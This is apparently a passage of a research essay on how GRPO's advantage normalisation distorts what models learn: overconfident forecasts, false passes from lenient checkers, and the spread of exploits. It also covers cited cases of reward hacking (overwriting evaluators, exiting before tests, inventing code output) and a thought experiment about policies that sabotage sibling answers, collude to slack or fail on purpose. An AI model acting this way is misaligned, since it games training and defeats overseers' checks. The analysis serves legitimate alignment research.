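$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

If the forecasts are clustered around c, the ratio of the spreads is c/(1 − c). With a true probability of 0.8 and forecasts around 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the update favours the honest forecast of 0.8. Once the forecasts reach 0.8, the ratio is 4 and the update favours 0.94. Once they reach 0.94, it favours about 0.985. The favoured forecast stays above the policy's current forecasts until they reach the highest value allowed.

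Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern when they simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with a true probability of 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation caused almost no bias when the forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bias towards overconfidence appeared when the forecasts clustered around 0.7, and the bias grew as the forecasts became more extreme. The log score and the Brier score gave similar results.

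### Forecasts of real events

Two studies of prediction-market questions found the same effect in larger models. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, using the Brier score and four answers per question. With division by the standard deviation, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%.

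Extreme forecasts are sometimes right, so these shares don't measure overconfidence directly. But the model also gave a probability of 0 to events it had described as only very unlikely. Turtel and colleagues give the same explanation as above, that the division removes the contrast between the modest gain from an extreme correct forecast and the large loss from an extreme wrong one. Their run without the division instead produced some answers that switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish.

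Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters that searched a news archive before each forecast. Many of their questions had more than two possible outcomes, and the Brier score for such questions runs from 0 to 2. The model scored 0.731 before training. Training on the Brier score improved this to 0.673 without dividing by the standard deviation, but worsened it to 0.763 with the division.

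About half of that difference comes from unusable answers, which counted as the worst possible forecast. The divided run produced 121 of them in 3,188 attempts, and the undivided run produced 3. A second pair of runs, trained on the log score, is easier to interpret because both had few unusable answers (10 and 13). Their Brier scores were 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Within each pair, the two runs did not differ significantly in how often the outcome they forecast as most likely happened.

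With more than two outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that, in a large group, the division changes the forecast that training favours by weighting each outcome's probability by the inverse of the spread of rewards under that outcome. The favoured forecast stays honest only if all the spreads are equal. It becomes more confident if the likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, and otherwise it can become flatter or move probability between outcomes. In their runs, the forecasts became overconfident. The proof assumes that all siblings have read the same evidence, which isn't true of agents that search for themselves.

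### Honest forecasts and reinforced forecasts

For an event with a true probability of 0.8, a reward-seeker would forecast 0.8, since the scoring rule is proper, but a reinforcement-seeker trained with division by the standard deviation would forecast a higher number than its siblings. In a large group with forecasts clustered around 0.8, its best forecast would be 0.94. In a group of two, any forecast above its sibling's would do equally well. If the siblings reasoned the same way, each would try to forecast higher than the others, up to the highest number allowed.

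Bereket and Leskovec confirm that, without division by the standard deviation, subtracting the group mean shrinks every forecast's average advantage by the same factor, so training reinforces the forecast with the highest expected reward most. The updates that included the division were enough on their own to produce the overconfidence, because they kept strengthening the higher forecasts. These experiments give no evidence that any model was aiming at reinforcement.

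This conflict doesn't arise on an ordinary pass-or-fail task, where a given answer to a given prompt always gets the same mark. Dividing by the standard deviation can then change how much weight one prompt gets relative to another, but it can't make a wrong answer preferable to a right one.

A pass-or-fail task can have the forecaster's problem if chance decides which answer is correct and the same outcome applies to all siblings. Suppose the policy must name the winner of a contest that A wins 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. In a large group, 60% of the siblings name A, 10% name B and 30% name C. Naming A earns the most reward on average, and without dividing by the standard deviation it also has the highest average advantage, 0.13 against 0.03 for B. With the division, the average advantage is 0.21 for A and 0.52 for B. Few siblings name B, so the group's rewards have a small standard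 deviation when B wins, and dividing by it magnifies the advantage of the siblings that named B.

The reversal disappears as more siblings name B. It can't occur with only two possible answers, because the spread is then the same whichever answer is correct.

The standard recommendation task has this structure because it scores every list in a group against the titles named by one randomly chosen person. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's in ten combinations of model and data set. Using the group's gave the better test score in six combinations and using the batch's in four, so any distortion did not consistently harm test scores.

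### Rewards that depend on the siblings

Even without division by the standard deviation, an answer's reinforcement can also differ from its reward if that reward depends on the other answers in its group. Trainers use such rewards to keep a model's answers varied, for example by adding a bonus for each answer that differs from the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that, with such rewards, subtracting the group mean changes what the policy learns.

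In a group of two, both answers get the bonus if they differ, and neither does if they match. Since the bonus is the same for both, subtracting the mean removes it, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore it. A reward-seeker would vary its answers to collect the bonus, while a reinforcement-seeker would ignore it and try to write the better of the two answers.

In larger groups, part of the bonus remains. To raise the group's average reward, an update should count an answer's effect on its siblings' rewards as much as its effect on its own. GRPO without the division gives the effect on the siblings a weight of −1/(G − 1), so an answer is reinforced more if it lowers the others' rewards. A bonus based on pairs of answers therefore keeps one third of its intended weight in a group of four and three sevenths in a group of eight. The fraction approaches one half as the group grows.

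The *Tournament* paper tested this on survey questions. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, so that its answers over many attempts would match the country's split of opinion. The reward favoured common opinions and penalised answers that matched another answer in the same group. The error in the table is the squared distance between the model's answers and the survey results. Before training, this error was 0.197. Team-GRPO, the paper's own method, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group.

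| Group size | GRPO, divided | GRPO, undivided | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.181 | 0.074 |

With two answers per question, both versions of GRPO learned to give the majority opinion almost every time, because the penalty for matching cancelled out. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. A plain policy-gradient method that didn't subtract the group mean reached an error of 0.131 with groups of two, so subtracting the mean caused most of the problem.

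The division can also help in such cases. In a simpler task, the same model chose among four options of different quality, with a bonus for differing from the other samples in its group. The ideal policy would have chosen the best option 54% of the time. With groups of four, the theory predicts 88% for undivided GRPO and 69% for divided GRPO, and the trained models came within about a percentage point of these predictions. With groups of six, both predictions are about 81%. The *Tournament* paper found no formula for this irregular effect and had to compute it case by case. Across six kinds of group-dependent reward, the division changed GRPO's score, measured as a percentage of Team-GRPO's, by at most nine percentage points, and never raised it to Team-GRPO's level.

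## Rare successes that are not solutions

GRPO gives its largest positive advantage to a lone success in a group, but a success only means that the checker passed the answer. The policy may have solved the problem, guessed the result, benefited from a checker error, or found an *exploit*, a way to pass the test without doing the task. Harder prompts make real solutions rarer, but they don't necessarily reduce the other kinds of pass.

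### How often a pass is false

Suppose a checker passes 1% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, 1% of its answers pass because they are correct and another 0.99% pass by mistake, so about half of all passes are false. On a prompt that it answers correctly 90% of the time, only about 0.1% of passes are false. The table also shows the result for a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers.

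| True success rate | False share of passes, 1% of wrong answers pass | False share of passes, 10% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 8% | 47% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% |

A checker's overall precision, the share of its passes that are correct, can hide this problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a precision of at least 99% for rule-based mathematics checkers. The checker in the middle column has that precision on a prompt the model solves 50% of the time, but its precision is only 50% on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time.

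Other checkers are more lenient. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured what share of wrong answers they catch. Public tests for code caught 82–91%, and constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35–56%. A language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13%. The right-hand column is therefore more realistic for code.

Lucky guesses are harder to count because the checker correctly accepts their results. *ContextRL* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, used a reward model to look for correct results reached through faulty reasoning. It found them in 8.9% of about 230,000 sampled answers, or roughly 15% of the answers with a correct result.

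Guessing could also help explain why policies learn slowly from their successes on hard prompts. Chakma and colleagues compared the gradients of correct answers across prompts. The gradients for easy prompts were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those for hard prompts, or 1.5 times after matching the number of correct answers per prompt. Lucky guesses would produce such a gap, but so could a wider variety of valid methods on hard prompts, and they do not identify the cause.

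### What a lone false pass receives

In a group of eight, a false pass among seven failures gets an advantage of 0.875 if only the mean is subtracted, 2.65 if the result is then divided by the standard deviation, and 7 if it is divided by the mean instead. These are 1.75, 2.65 and 7 times what a success gets in an evenly split group under the same method. Subtracting the mean already gives extra weight to the least trustworthy passes. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that ratio of 1.75 about 1.5 times as large, and dividing by the mean makes it four times as large.

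A false pass also reduces the advantage of a real solution in the same group. When a group has one real solution, one false pass lowers that solution's advantage from 2.65 to 1.73 under GRPO, from 0.875 to 0.75 without division, and from 7 to 3 with division by the mean.

The same problem affects failures on easy prompts. If a checker wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, about half the failures on a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time are false. A lone false failure gets an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO, −0.875 without division and −1 with division by the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies unreliable verdicts on both very hard and very easy prompts, while dividing by the mean does so only on hard ones.

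On hard prompts, false failures can leave a group with no training signal, because rejecting the only correct answer gives every answer the same reward. *TinyV* (2025) found that a rule-based mathematics checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all sampled answers during training, which slowed early learning on challenging prompts.

### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

A large advantage for a false pass doesn't necessarily mislead the policy on average. Two different checkers could give false passes at the same rate on a prompt that the policy can't solve. One passes any answer at random with a probability of 1%, and the other passes every answer that uses a certain trick, as 1% of the policy's answers do. With either checker, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain a pass, and a lone pass gets an advantage of 2.65.

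With the random checker, every answer has the same chance of a large positive advantage and the same chance of a small negative one when another answer in its group passes. These average to zero, so no answer gains in the long run. With the other checker, only answers that contain the trick get positive advantages, so training makes the trick more common.

Random errors can be added to the earlier formula for the average update. Let t be the true success rate, f the chance that a wrong answer passes and m the chance that a correct one fails. The success rate that the checker reports is then

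$$p = f + J\,t, \qquad J = 1 - f - m,$$

and the average update is

$$w_G(p)\,\nabla_\theta p \;=\; J\,w_G(p)\,\nabla_\theta t.$$

As long as J is positive, the update still raises the true success rate, but more slowly. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the large-group version of this result. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with injected errors. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

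Random false passes even weaken GRPO's preference for hard prompts, because they make those prompts look easier. With f at 10% and groups of eight, the weight of a prompt with a 1% success rate falls from 1.41 to 1.24 times that of a prompt with a 50% success rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) explains that the errors keep the spread of rewards from shrinking towards zero. But the paper also proves that if training includes a fixed penalty for drifting from a reference model, the weaker signal lowers final accuracy, however long training lasts.

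Averaging also requires many samples, and hard prompts produce few successes. In one of Hou's experiments, the untrained model solved only 0.23% of its problems, so at the start of training each update had an average of about 0.6 correct answers out of 256. After 80 steps, accuracy was 8.9% with one random seed and 1.3% with the other. The checker was exact, so grading errors did not cause this gap, and chance alone can determine what a policy learns from rare successes.

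A trainer could guard against random false passes by ignoring any pass that is the only one in its group. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar rule to evaluate image generators, requiring at least two passes in 256 attempts. On an unsolvable prompt with a 1% false-pass rate, 0.3% of groups of eight contain two or more passes. But the rule would discard most real solutions to hard prompts, and it wouldn't stop a trick that works every time.

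### How an exploit spreads

Suppose an exploit always passes and no other answer to the prompt does. GRPO reinforces each use of the exploit most when it first appears. In a group of eight, the advantage per use is 2.65 when one answer uses the exploit, 1.00 when four do, 0.38 when seven do and zero when all eight do. The total advantage across all uses peaks when half the group uses it. When seven answers use it, the one honest attempt fails and gets −2.65, so GRPO strongly penalises the last attempts to do the task properly.

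Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up this process moderately. In the toy policy, an exploit needs about a quarter fewer updates to grow from 1% to 50% of answers with the division than without it, when learning rates are chosen so that both rules are equally fast at 50%.

On prompts that the policy can also solve, an exploit competes with real solutions, and in any one group it gets the same advantage as they do. Rad and colleagues show that when several methods pass equally well, the one with the highest initial probability eventually wins, because the policy samples it most often. If an exploit behaves like any other passing method, one that starts at 2% would beat a solution at 1% but lose to a solution at 50%. Its large advantage when rare therefore doesn't guarantee that it spreads. It is most likely to spread on prompts with few real solutions.

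Some observations fit this account. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Its early attempts failed and it stopped making them, but it later succeeded, most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce. One model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the problems.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect of difficulty in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained models on programming problems whose tests had three known exploits, such as exiting the program before the tests ran. Cheating became more consistent after they switched to problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. In some runs, the models had learned about the exploits from earlier training documents instead of the prompt, and cheating emerged only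 with larger groups and a looser upper clipping limit. Larger groups make a rare exploit more likely to appear and also increase its advantage when it does, so the result doesn't separate these two effects.

### Training with faulty checkers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and repeatable errors. They used DAPO to train models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with four answers per problem and up to 500 training steps. They then used an exact checker to measure accuracy on new problems. The table gives the results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

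| Checker used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two trigger words had different effects because answers with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic, whereas for "python" the model learned to write code and then make up its output.

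The triggers also had to be reliable and fairly common. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training was close to normal. Egashira and colleagues tested dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Among the rarer phrases, those associated with wrong answers usually faded, while those associated with correct answers spread. One that faded, "let me verify", appeared in 5.9% of answers at the start. This is evidence that a large advantage alone doesn't make every rare exploit take over.

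Studies of random errors disagree about whether false passes or false failures do more harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The model's average score over six benchmarks and three seeds was 48.4 with an exact checker, 47.8 with 10% false failures, and 46.8 with 10% false passes. Rad and colleagues also found false passes more harmful. With J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 for an exact checker. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false failures more harmful for two small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K.

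Dividing by the standard deviation could contribute to this disagreement. Without the division, a 10% rate of false passes shrinks the average update as much as a 10% rate of false failures. With the division and groups of eight, a prompt truly solved 20% of the time has a difficulty weight of 1.79 under false passes and 1.93 under false failures. These weights swap for a prompt truly solved 80% of the time. False passes should therefore slow learning more on hard prompts and false failures more on easy ones, but the difference is small and none of these studies tested for it.

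Hou's experiment used symmetric errors, so it can't separate the effects of false positives and false negatives. Training with 10% of the checker's verdicts flipped produced 91% or 106% of the normal improvement on GSM8K, depending on the seed, while rewarding only the required format produced 30% or 16%. Hou argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation exactly cancels the weakening caused by random flips, but flipped rewards are still 1 or 0, so their standard deviation doesn't shrink in proportion to J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. El Mansouri and colleagues show that, for a large group, the signal is multiplied by J times the true standard deviation divided by the observed one. When the model solves a prompt half the time, symmetric flips don't change the standard deviation, so the division doesn't offset any of the weakening.

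Naturally occurring grading errors can be repeatable without becoming more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that always accept the same wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and that false passes didn't increase over 800 steps. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports worse results from adding problems with weak or faulty tests, including early plateaus and complete breakdowns.

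### Whether the division makes it worse

Three of these studies changed the divisor, but none isolated its effect on false passes for hard prompts. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with Dr. GRPO and found broadly the same pattern, including the breakdown with "python". But they used four answers per group, so the standard deviation of a mixed group is either 0.43 or 0.50. Dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of these groups by at most 15%, which is too little for this test to be very informative.

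El Mansouri and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K using two imperfect reward models as checkers. The first passed 22% of wrong answers and failed 32% of correct ones. Compared with exact rewards, it lowered the score by 1.9 percentage points for GRPO and 1.7 for Dr. GRPO. The second passed only 2% of wrong answers but failed 39% of correct ones, and it lowered the score by 6.0 points for GRPO and 3.4 for Dr. GRPO. The larger gap between the methods with the second checker fits the prediction that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies false failures on easy prompts, since this model solved about three quarters of the problems. But each result is a single score, and Dr. GRPO also drops the length term.

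The evidence is more direct for division by the mean. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project, Budianu and Bejar compared it with no division in a simulation with 48 prompts and groups of eight. Flipping 20% of the rewards reduced accuracy from 0.67 to 0.25 with division by the mean, and from 0.89 to 0.70 without division. On the hard prompts, accuracy with division by the mean fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

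The rule was also applied to recorded answers from a real model on Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by arithmetic. With 10% of rewards flipped, false passes received 31% of the gradient weight. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained under this noise, its single-attempt accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.30. Giving less weight early in training to groups with few passes raised it to 0.42, though each result came from one run.

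Budianu and Bejar did not test division by the standard deviation, and Golechha and colleagues report no comparison of divisors. The claim that GRPO's division promotes exploits on hard prompts is therefore an inference from the formula. For groups of eight, the formula predicts a moderate effect, and how often the model actually solves the prompt probably matters more.

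## How a policy seeking reinforcement would divide its effort

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a policy seeking reinforcement would put somewhat more effort into very hard and very easy prompts, relative to medium ones, than a policy seeking reward. It would often still put most of its effort into medium prompts, because a little extra effort tends to raise the success rate most there. Without this scaling, both policies would split their effort the same way.

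These answers come from a thought experiment that applies the earlier formulas to a hypothetical policy. The works cited below provide definitions, formulas and evidence about effort, but none calculates how such a policy would divide its effort.

These conclusions assume that each answer seeks reinforcement for itself. They change if the whole policy, or a disposition that only some answers share, seeks it instead.

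### When effort is scarce

Effort here means reasoning tokens. Trainers normally treat each prompt as a separate episode, so tokens spent on one prompt don't reduce the number available for another. Both kinds of policy would then put full effort into every prompt. They would have to choose between prompts only if something limited the total number of tokens they could spend across them.

Several tasks may share an episode and its token limit. Trainers often give such an episode a single total reward, and GRPO then computes a single advantage for it. In a large group, the attempt with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected advantage, so a policy seeking reinforcement would behave like one seeking reward. The difficulty weights would matter only if the trainer compared the group's results on each task separately.

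Another possibility is that model capacity is limited, so that improving on one prompt can make the model worse on another. The difficulty weights in the updates then determine the trade-off, not a choice by the policy. The weights affect the final result only if the model can't learn to solve every prompt.

Trainers can also discourage long responses by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. GRPO divides the penalty by the standard deviation along with the rest of the reward, so that case needs its own analysis. In the simplest case, there is no penalty, the policy has a fixed number of tokens to split between several prompts, and the trainer computes advantages for each prompt separately.

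### One answer with fixed siblings

Suppose an answer can raise its own chance of success but can't affect its siblings. Its expected advantage then rises by

$$\text{rise in its success probability} \times w_G(p),$$

where p is the siblings' success rate. This holds for large rises as well as small ones, because the gap between success and failure depends only on the siblings' results.

Without division by the standard deviation, every prompt has the same weight, so a reinforcement-seeker would allocate effort exactly as a reward-seeker does. With the division and groups of eight, the weight is 2.47 for prompts with a 5% or 95% chance of success and 1.86 for a prompt with a 50% chance. If a given amount of effort raised the success probability by one percentage point on any of these prompts, a reward-seeker would be indifferent between them, while a reinforcement-seeker would prefer the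 5% and 95% prompts equally over the 50% prompt.

Effort may instead raise the log-odds of success by the same amount on every problem. A small increase in the log-odds raises the probability p by p(1 − p) times that increase, which is over five times as much at 50% as at 5% or 95%. The table gives the gain per unit of log-odds for a small amount of effort.

| Policy | Prompt at 5% | Prompt at 50% | Prompt at 95% |
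|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | 0.0475 | 0.250 | 0.0475 |
| Reinforcement-seeker, undivided, G = 8 | 0.0416 | 0.219 | 0.0416 |
| Reinforcement-seeker, divided, G = 8 | 0.117 | 0.464 | 0.117 |
| Reinforcement-seeker, divided, very large group | 0.218 | 0.500 | 0.218 |

All of these policies would work on the medium prompt first. Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the ratio of the medium prompt's gain to the hard prompt's from 5.3 to 4.0 in groups of eight, and to 2.3 in very large groups.

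In general, the two kinds of policy disagree only when effort raises the success probability somewhat less on the hard prompt than on the medium one. If the rise is larger on the hard prompt, both prefer the hard prompt, and if it is much smaller, both prefer the medium one. The next table shows what percentage of the medium prompt's rise the hard prompt's rise must exceed for a reinforcement-seeker to prefer the hard prompt. For a reward-seeker, the threshold is 100%.

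| Group size | Weight at 5% or 95% | Weight at 50% | Rise needed on the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 75% of the medium prompt's |
| 16 | 3.27 | 1.93 | 59% |
| Very large | 4.59 | 2.00 | 44% |

A large amount of effort can change which prompt the policy prefers. Suppose the policy can multiply the odds of success by 19 on one prompt. It could raise a hard prompt from 5% to 50% or a medium prompt from 50% to 95%. Both rises are 45 percentage points, so a reward-seeker would be indifferent. A reinforcement-seeker in a group of eight would choose the hard prompt, for a gain of 1.11 instead of 0.84. It would start to prefer the hard prompt once it could multiply the odds by about 11.

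The same effort on the easy prompt would raise its success probability from 95% to 99.7% and bring a gain of only 0.12. Easy and hard prompts have equal weights, but the easy prompt has at most five points left to gain. Its weight matters more when the policy decides where to save effort. If slacking on an answer lowers its success probability by 50 points, the policy loses 1.24 when sibling answers succeed 95% of the time and 0.93 when they succeed half the time. A reward-seeker would lose 0.5 in both cases. A reinforcement-seeker would therefore be more careful not to slack on prompts where sibling answers almost always succeed.

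To act on these differences, the policy has to estimate how often its other answers to the same prompt succeed, without access to their results. A rough estimate would be enough. The weight is the same at a 5% success rate as at 95%, so the policy only has to distinguish prompts with extreme success rates from those with medium ones.

Clipping would reduce the incentive to seek large advantages. Redwood Research suggests that a policy trained with clipping might still seek return, but only up to a point.

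### What extra reasoning achieves

Evidence on reasoning length fits the log-odds model better than the equal-points model. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared longer and shorter answers to the same mathematics questions from three Qwen3 models. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model solved at most 25% of the time or more than 75% of the time. On questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for both shorter and longer answers.

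This comparison doesn't show what would happen if a model were made to think longer, since an answer may be long because the reasoning has gone wrong. A second finding gives another reason not to equate length with useful effort. When He and colleagues trained the smallest model with a reward for brevity, its accuracy rose on many questions that it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time.

The model generates many tokens after it has settled on its answer. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, found that about 40% of the reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 came after the final answer first appeared, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the MATH500 benchmark, the first complete answer matched the final one 96% of the time. A policy with limited effort could save most of these tokens on any prompt, whatever the policy's aim.

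*DART* (2025) plots accuracy against reasoning length for individual MATH-500 problems and finds an S-shaped curve, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A large amount of effort may therefore help on a hard problem even if a small amount achieves nothing, as in the example with odds multiplied by 19. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level of MATH-500 to 7,500 for the hardest. These levels describe the problems rather than a particular model's success rate, so a level-5 problem can still be a medium prompt for a strong model.

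Existing models don't all respond to difficulty alike. *OckBench* (2025) found that token use generally rose as pass rates fell across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models. On problems with pass rates near zero, token use varied widely and was often high. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), some models used fewer tokens in failed attempts at harder problems. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 31,300 to 19,900. The paper's simplest explanation is that these models give up on lines of reasoning sooner when problems are hard.

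Neither pattern is enough to identify a reinforcement-seeker, because a reward-seeker could also work longer on a hard problem if it expected the effort to help, or give up early if it didn't. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need to know how much the success rate on each prompt rises with extra effort, and then look at choices where the rise on the hard prompt is between 75% and 100% of the rise on the medium prompt.

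### When the reward includes a length penalty

With a length penalty, the reward already accounts for effort. If the group is very large, dividing by its standard deviation scales the benefit of success and the length penalty equally, so the reinforcement-seeker would choose the same length as the reward-seeker on every prompt. In a group of eight, the answer's own reward affects the standard deviation, which can greatly change that choice.

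Suppose all seven of an answer's siblings solve an easy prompt, and their rewards after the length penalty are 0.87, 0.88 and so on up to 0.93. The policy can write the answer at the normal pace, for a guaranteed reward of 0.90 and an advantage of 0, or rush it, for a reward of 0.94 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A policy seeking reward would rush only if the risk of failure were below about 4%.

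Rushing has an advantage of 1.53 if it succeeds and −2.64 if it fails, so the reinforcement-seeker would accept up to a 37% risk of failure. In a group of eight, the advantage can't fall below −2.65, however much worse the failure is than a normal success, while dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small saving in length. Without the division, the advantages stay in proportion to the rewards, and the acceptable risk returns to 4%.

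A length penalty can therefore reverse the earlier conclusion about easy prompts. When rewards are only 1 or 0, a policy seeking reinforcement would take extra care not to fail where the other attempts in the group succeed, but with a length penalty it might take large risks to finish slightly sooner than they do.

On hard prompts, the result depends on whether the length penalty also applies to failed answers. According to *DRPO* (2025), existing methods generally reduce the rewards of correct answers only. If the other seven answers in the group fail and get 0, a success gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the penalty leaves its reward at 0.9 or 0.3. Suppose a short attempt succeeds 2% of the time and gets a reward of 0.9, while a long one succeeds 5% of the time and gets 0.3. The short attempt has the higher expected reward (0.018 against 0.015), but the long one has the higher expected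 advantage (0.13 against 0.05).

If failures are also penalized for length, the reinforcement-seeker may give up sooner. Suppose all seven siblings fail, with penalties spaced evenly from 0.07 to 0.13. A normal attempt would also fail, with a penalty of 0.10, while a longer attempt would have a penalty of 0.20 but might succeed. A reward-seeker would make the longer attempt if its chance of success exceeded 10%. A reinforcement-seeker would need a chance of about 47%, because a long failure gets an advantage of −2.30 and a success only 2.64.

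He and colleagues trained models with a penalty of this second kind. At first, Qwen3-4B wrote shorter answers and stayed about as accurate. Later its answers grew longer again, mainly because the incorrect ones did. He and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete solutions. So the model didn't end up giving up early on hard questions, although the penalty on failures would have rewarded this.

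A penalty can also give a correct answer a negative advantage. In an example from *DRPO*, three of six answers are correct, and length penalties reduce their rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The longest correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, but it would have been about −0.64 if the answer had been wrong. A policy seeking reinforcement would still prefer the long success to a failure, even though training makes both less likely.

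Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that length penalties and poor oversight can make careless, low-effort work the best strategy for an AI that tries to perform well in training. This risk is not specific to GRPO, but the calculations above show that dividing by the standard deviation can give even a small length penalty this effect when the siblings all get the same result.

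### Return and relative reward

The single answer in these calculations resembles a "return-on-the-action seeker", one of the types of AI described in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. The essay uses "fitness-seekers" for AIs that aim at being selected by training or deployment, or at one of the immediate causes of selection. A return-on-the-action seeker tries to maximise the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting less.

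With a single reward at the end of each episode, a return-on-the-action seeker would behave exactly like a reward-seeker, because every action has the same return. The essay argues that training with several rewards could favour the return-seeker, since return determines how strongly training reinforces an action. GRPO turns the return into an advantage before updating the policy, so a policy that sought a high advantage would be pursuing a quantity even closer to the update. It could behave differently from a return-seeker even with a single reward per episode.

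The essay also describes zero-sum seekers, which try to get a higher reward than other attempts at the same prompt. An attempt can raise its advantage by lowering the others' rewards, and Redwood Research points out that GRPO would reinforce an attempt that found a way to do this. Attempts normally run separately and can't affect each other, so sabotage would require something they share, such as files or a grading program with memory.

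A policy that could sabotage the other answers in its group would gain the most by doing so on easy prompts. If all eight answers are correct, each has an advantage of 0. A correct answer that made one of the others fail would get 0.38, and one that made all seven fail would get 2.65. On a hard prompt, most of the other answers fail anyway, so there are few left to sabotage.

Subtracting the mean is enough to create an incentive to make sibling answers fail. Without division by the standard deviation, making one correct sibling fail always adds 0.125 to an answer's advantage in a group of eight, one seventh of the gain from its own success. With division, the amount depends on the rewards in the group. If a failed answer has seven correct siblings, making one of them fail would raise its advantage from −2.65 to −1.73, about a third of the gain from its own success.

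*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* describes GRPO without standard-deviation scaling as a zero-sum game in which each answer's payoff is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. The paper compares the game to natural selection in small populations, which can favour spite because harming a rival improves an individual's relative position.

### The policy as a whole

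The calculation for a single answer holds the other answers in its group fixed, but the same policy writes all of them. If the policy puts more effort into every answer to a prompt, each success lowers the advantage of the other successes. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, whether or not they are divided by the standard deviation, so a policy trying to maximise its total advantage would have no reason to prefer one allocation of effort to another.

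If effort carried even a small penalty, the policy would do best by this measure by making no effort on any answer. Suppose a prompt can be solved only with effort, and effort guarantees success. If the policy makes an effort on all eight answers or on none, each gets 0. If it makes an effort on just one, that answer gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each answer gets more with effort than without it, whatever happens in the others, but the group as a whole gains nothing.

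Training would break up an agreement to slack if the policy occasionally tried on some answers. Those answers would succeed where the others failed, and GRPO would reinforce them strongly. If the policy never tried, all the answers in each group would get the same reward, so training wouldn't push it to start. Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning should in theory favour actions that don't reciprocate cooperation, but it considers this a fragile protection against collusion. An agreement to slack would be easier to keep on hard prompts, where the policy would usually fail even if it tried.

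A policy that instead sought the largest possible update would aim to succeed on half its attempts, because an evenly split group has the largest spread. With groups of eight, the absolute advantages add up to an average of 1.9 at a 95% success rate and 7.4 at 50%. The policy would have to deliberately fail some attempts at easy prompts, and on hard ones it would try as hard as it could to reach 50%.

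This strategy would undermine itself because the updates would make deliberate failure less likely. In an evenly split group, each success has an advantage of 1 and each deliberate failure has an advantage of −1. The update is large because it moves the policy towards the successes and away from the failures. The policy could keep failing deliberately only if something outside these updates kept restoring the tendency.

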